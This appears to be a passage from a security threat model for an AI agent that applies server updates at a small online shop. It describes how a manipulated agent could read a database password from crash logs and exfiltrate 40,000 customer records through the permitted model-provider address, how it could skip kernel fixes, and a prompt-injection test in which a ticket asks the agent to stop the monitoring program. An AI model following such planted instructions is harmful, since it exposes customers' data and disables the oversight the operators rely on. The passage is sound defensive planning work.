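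The helper arrangement relies on the server's kernel. If a flaw like Copy Fail let *updater* become root, the worst case would be the same as with root on the server. A manipulated agent could make this more likely by skipping the kernel update that fixes the flaw, which is one reason to check the installed versions from another machine.

The error logs could expose the database even to an agent without root. Programs sometimes print their settings when they crash, and those settings might include the database password. An agent running as *updater* could then read the password in the log, connect to the database and copy all 40,000 customer records. The firewall might not stop it from sending them out. For example, an attacker could supply their own key for the model provider and have the agent upload the records to the provider, whose address the firewall permits. The company can close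 this route by having the database accept connections only from the website's account on the server, so that there is no password to leak.

The company should test these assumptions with realistic attacks. OpenAI suggests hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful text and tracing them to the system they would affect. For example, an administrator could file a ticket about a genuine fault and add a request to stop the monitoring program. The test succeeds if the monitoring program keeps running, whether or not the model tries to stop it.

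### The loss the company accepts

A malicious release from a listed software source would still run as root and could copy the customer database. The company would face this risk even if an employee installed every update by hand, so the risk needs a separate entry in the risk register. The risks from the agent are smaller once it runs under a restricted account with a helper and the database no longer accepts a password.

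The agent could still disclose what it reads, because no firewall rule reliably stops every leak through a permitted address. It could also leave a fix uninstalled until the next version check, or install a genuine update that breaks the website at 02:00. An employee would notice at 08:00 and need two hours to undo the update. The site would be offline for eight hours, and the company would miss about 17 orders at its average rate.

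With these illustrative figures, the company should be able to write:

"We cannot prevent a manipulated or mistaken agent from disclosing our error logs and 200 support tickets, delaying a security fix by a day, or taking the shop offline for eight hours. We can bear these losses because the tickets omit names and contact details, the agent cannot reach the customer database or the backups, and we can repair the damage with three hours of work."
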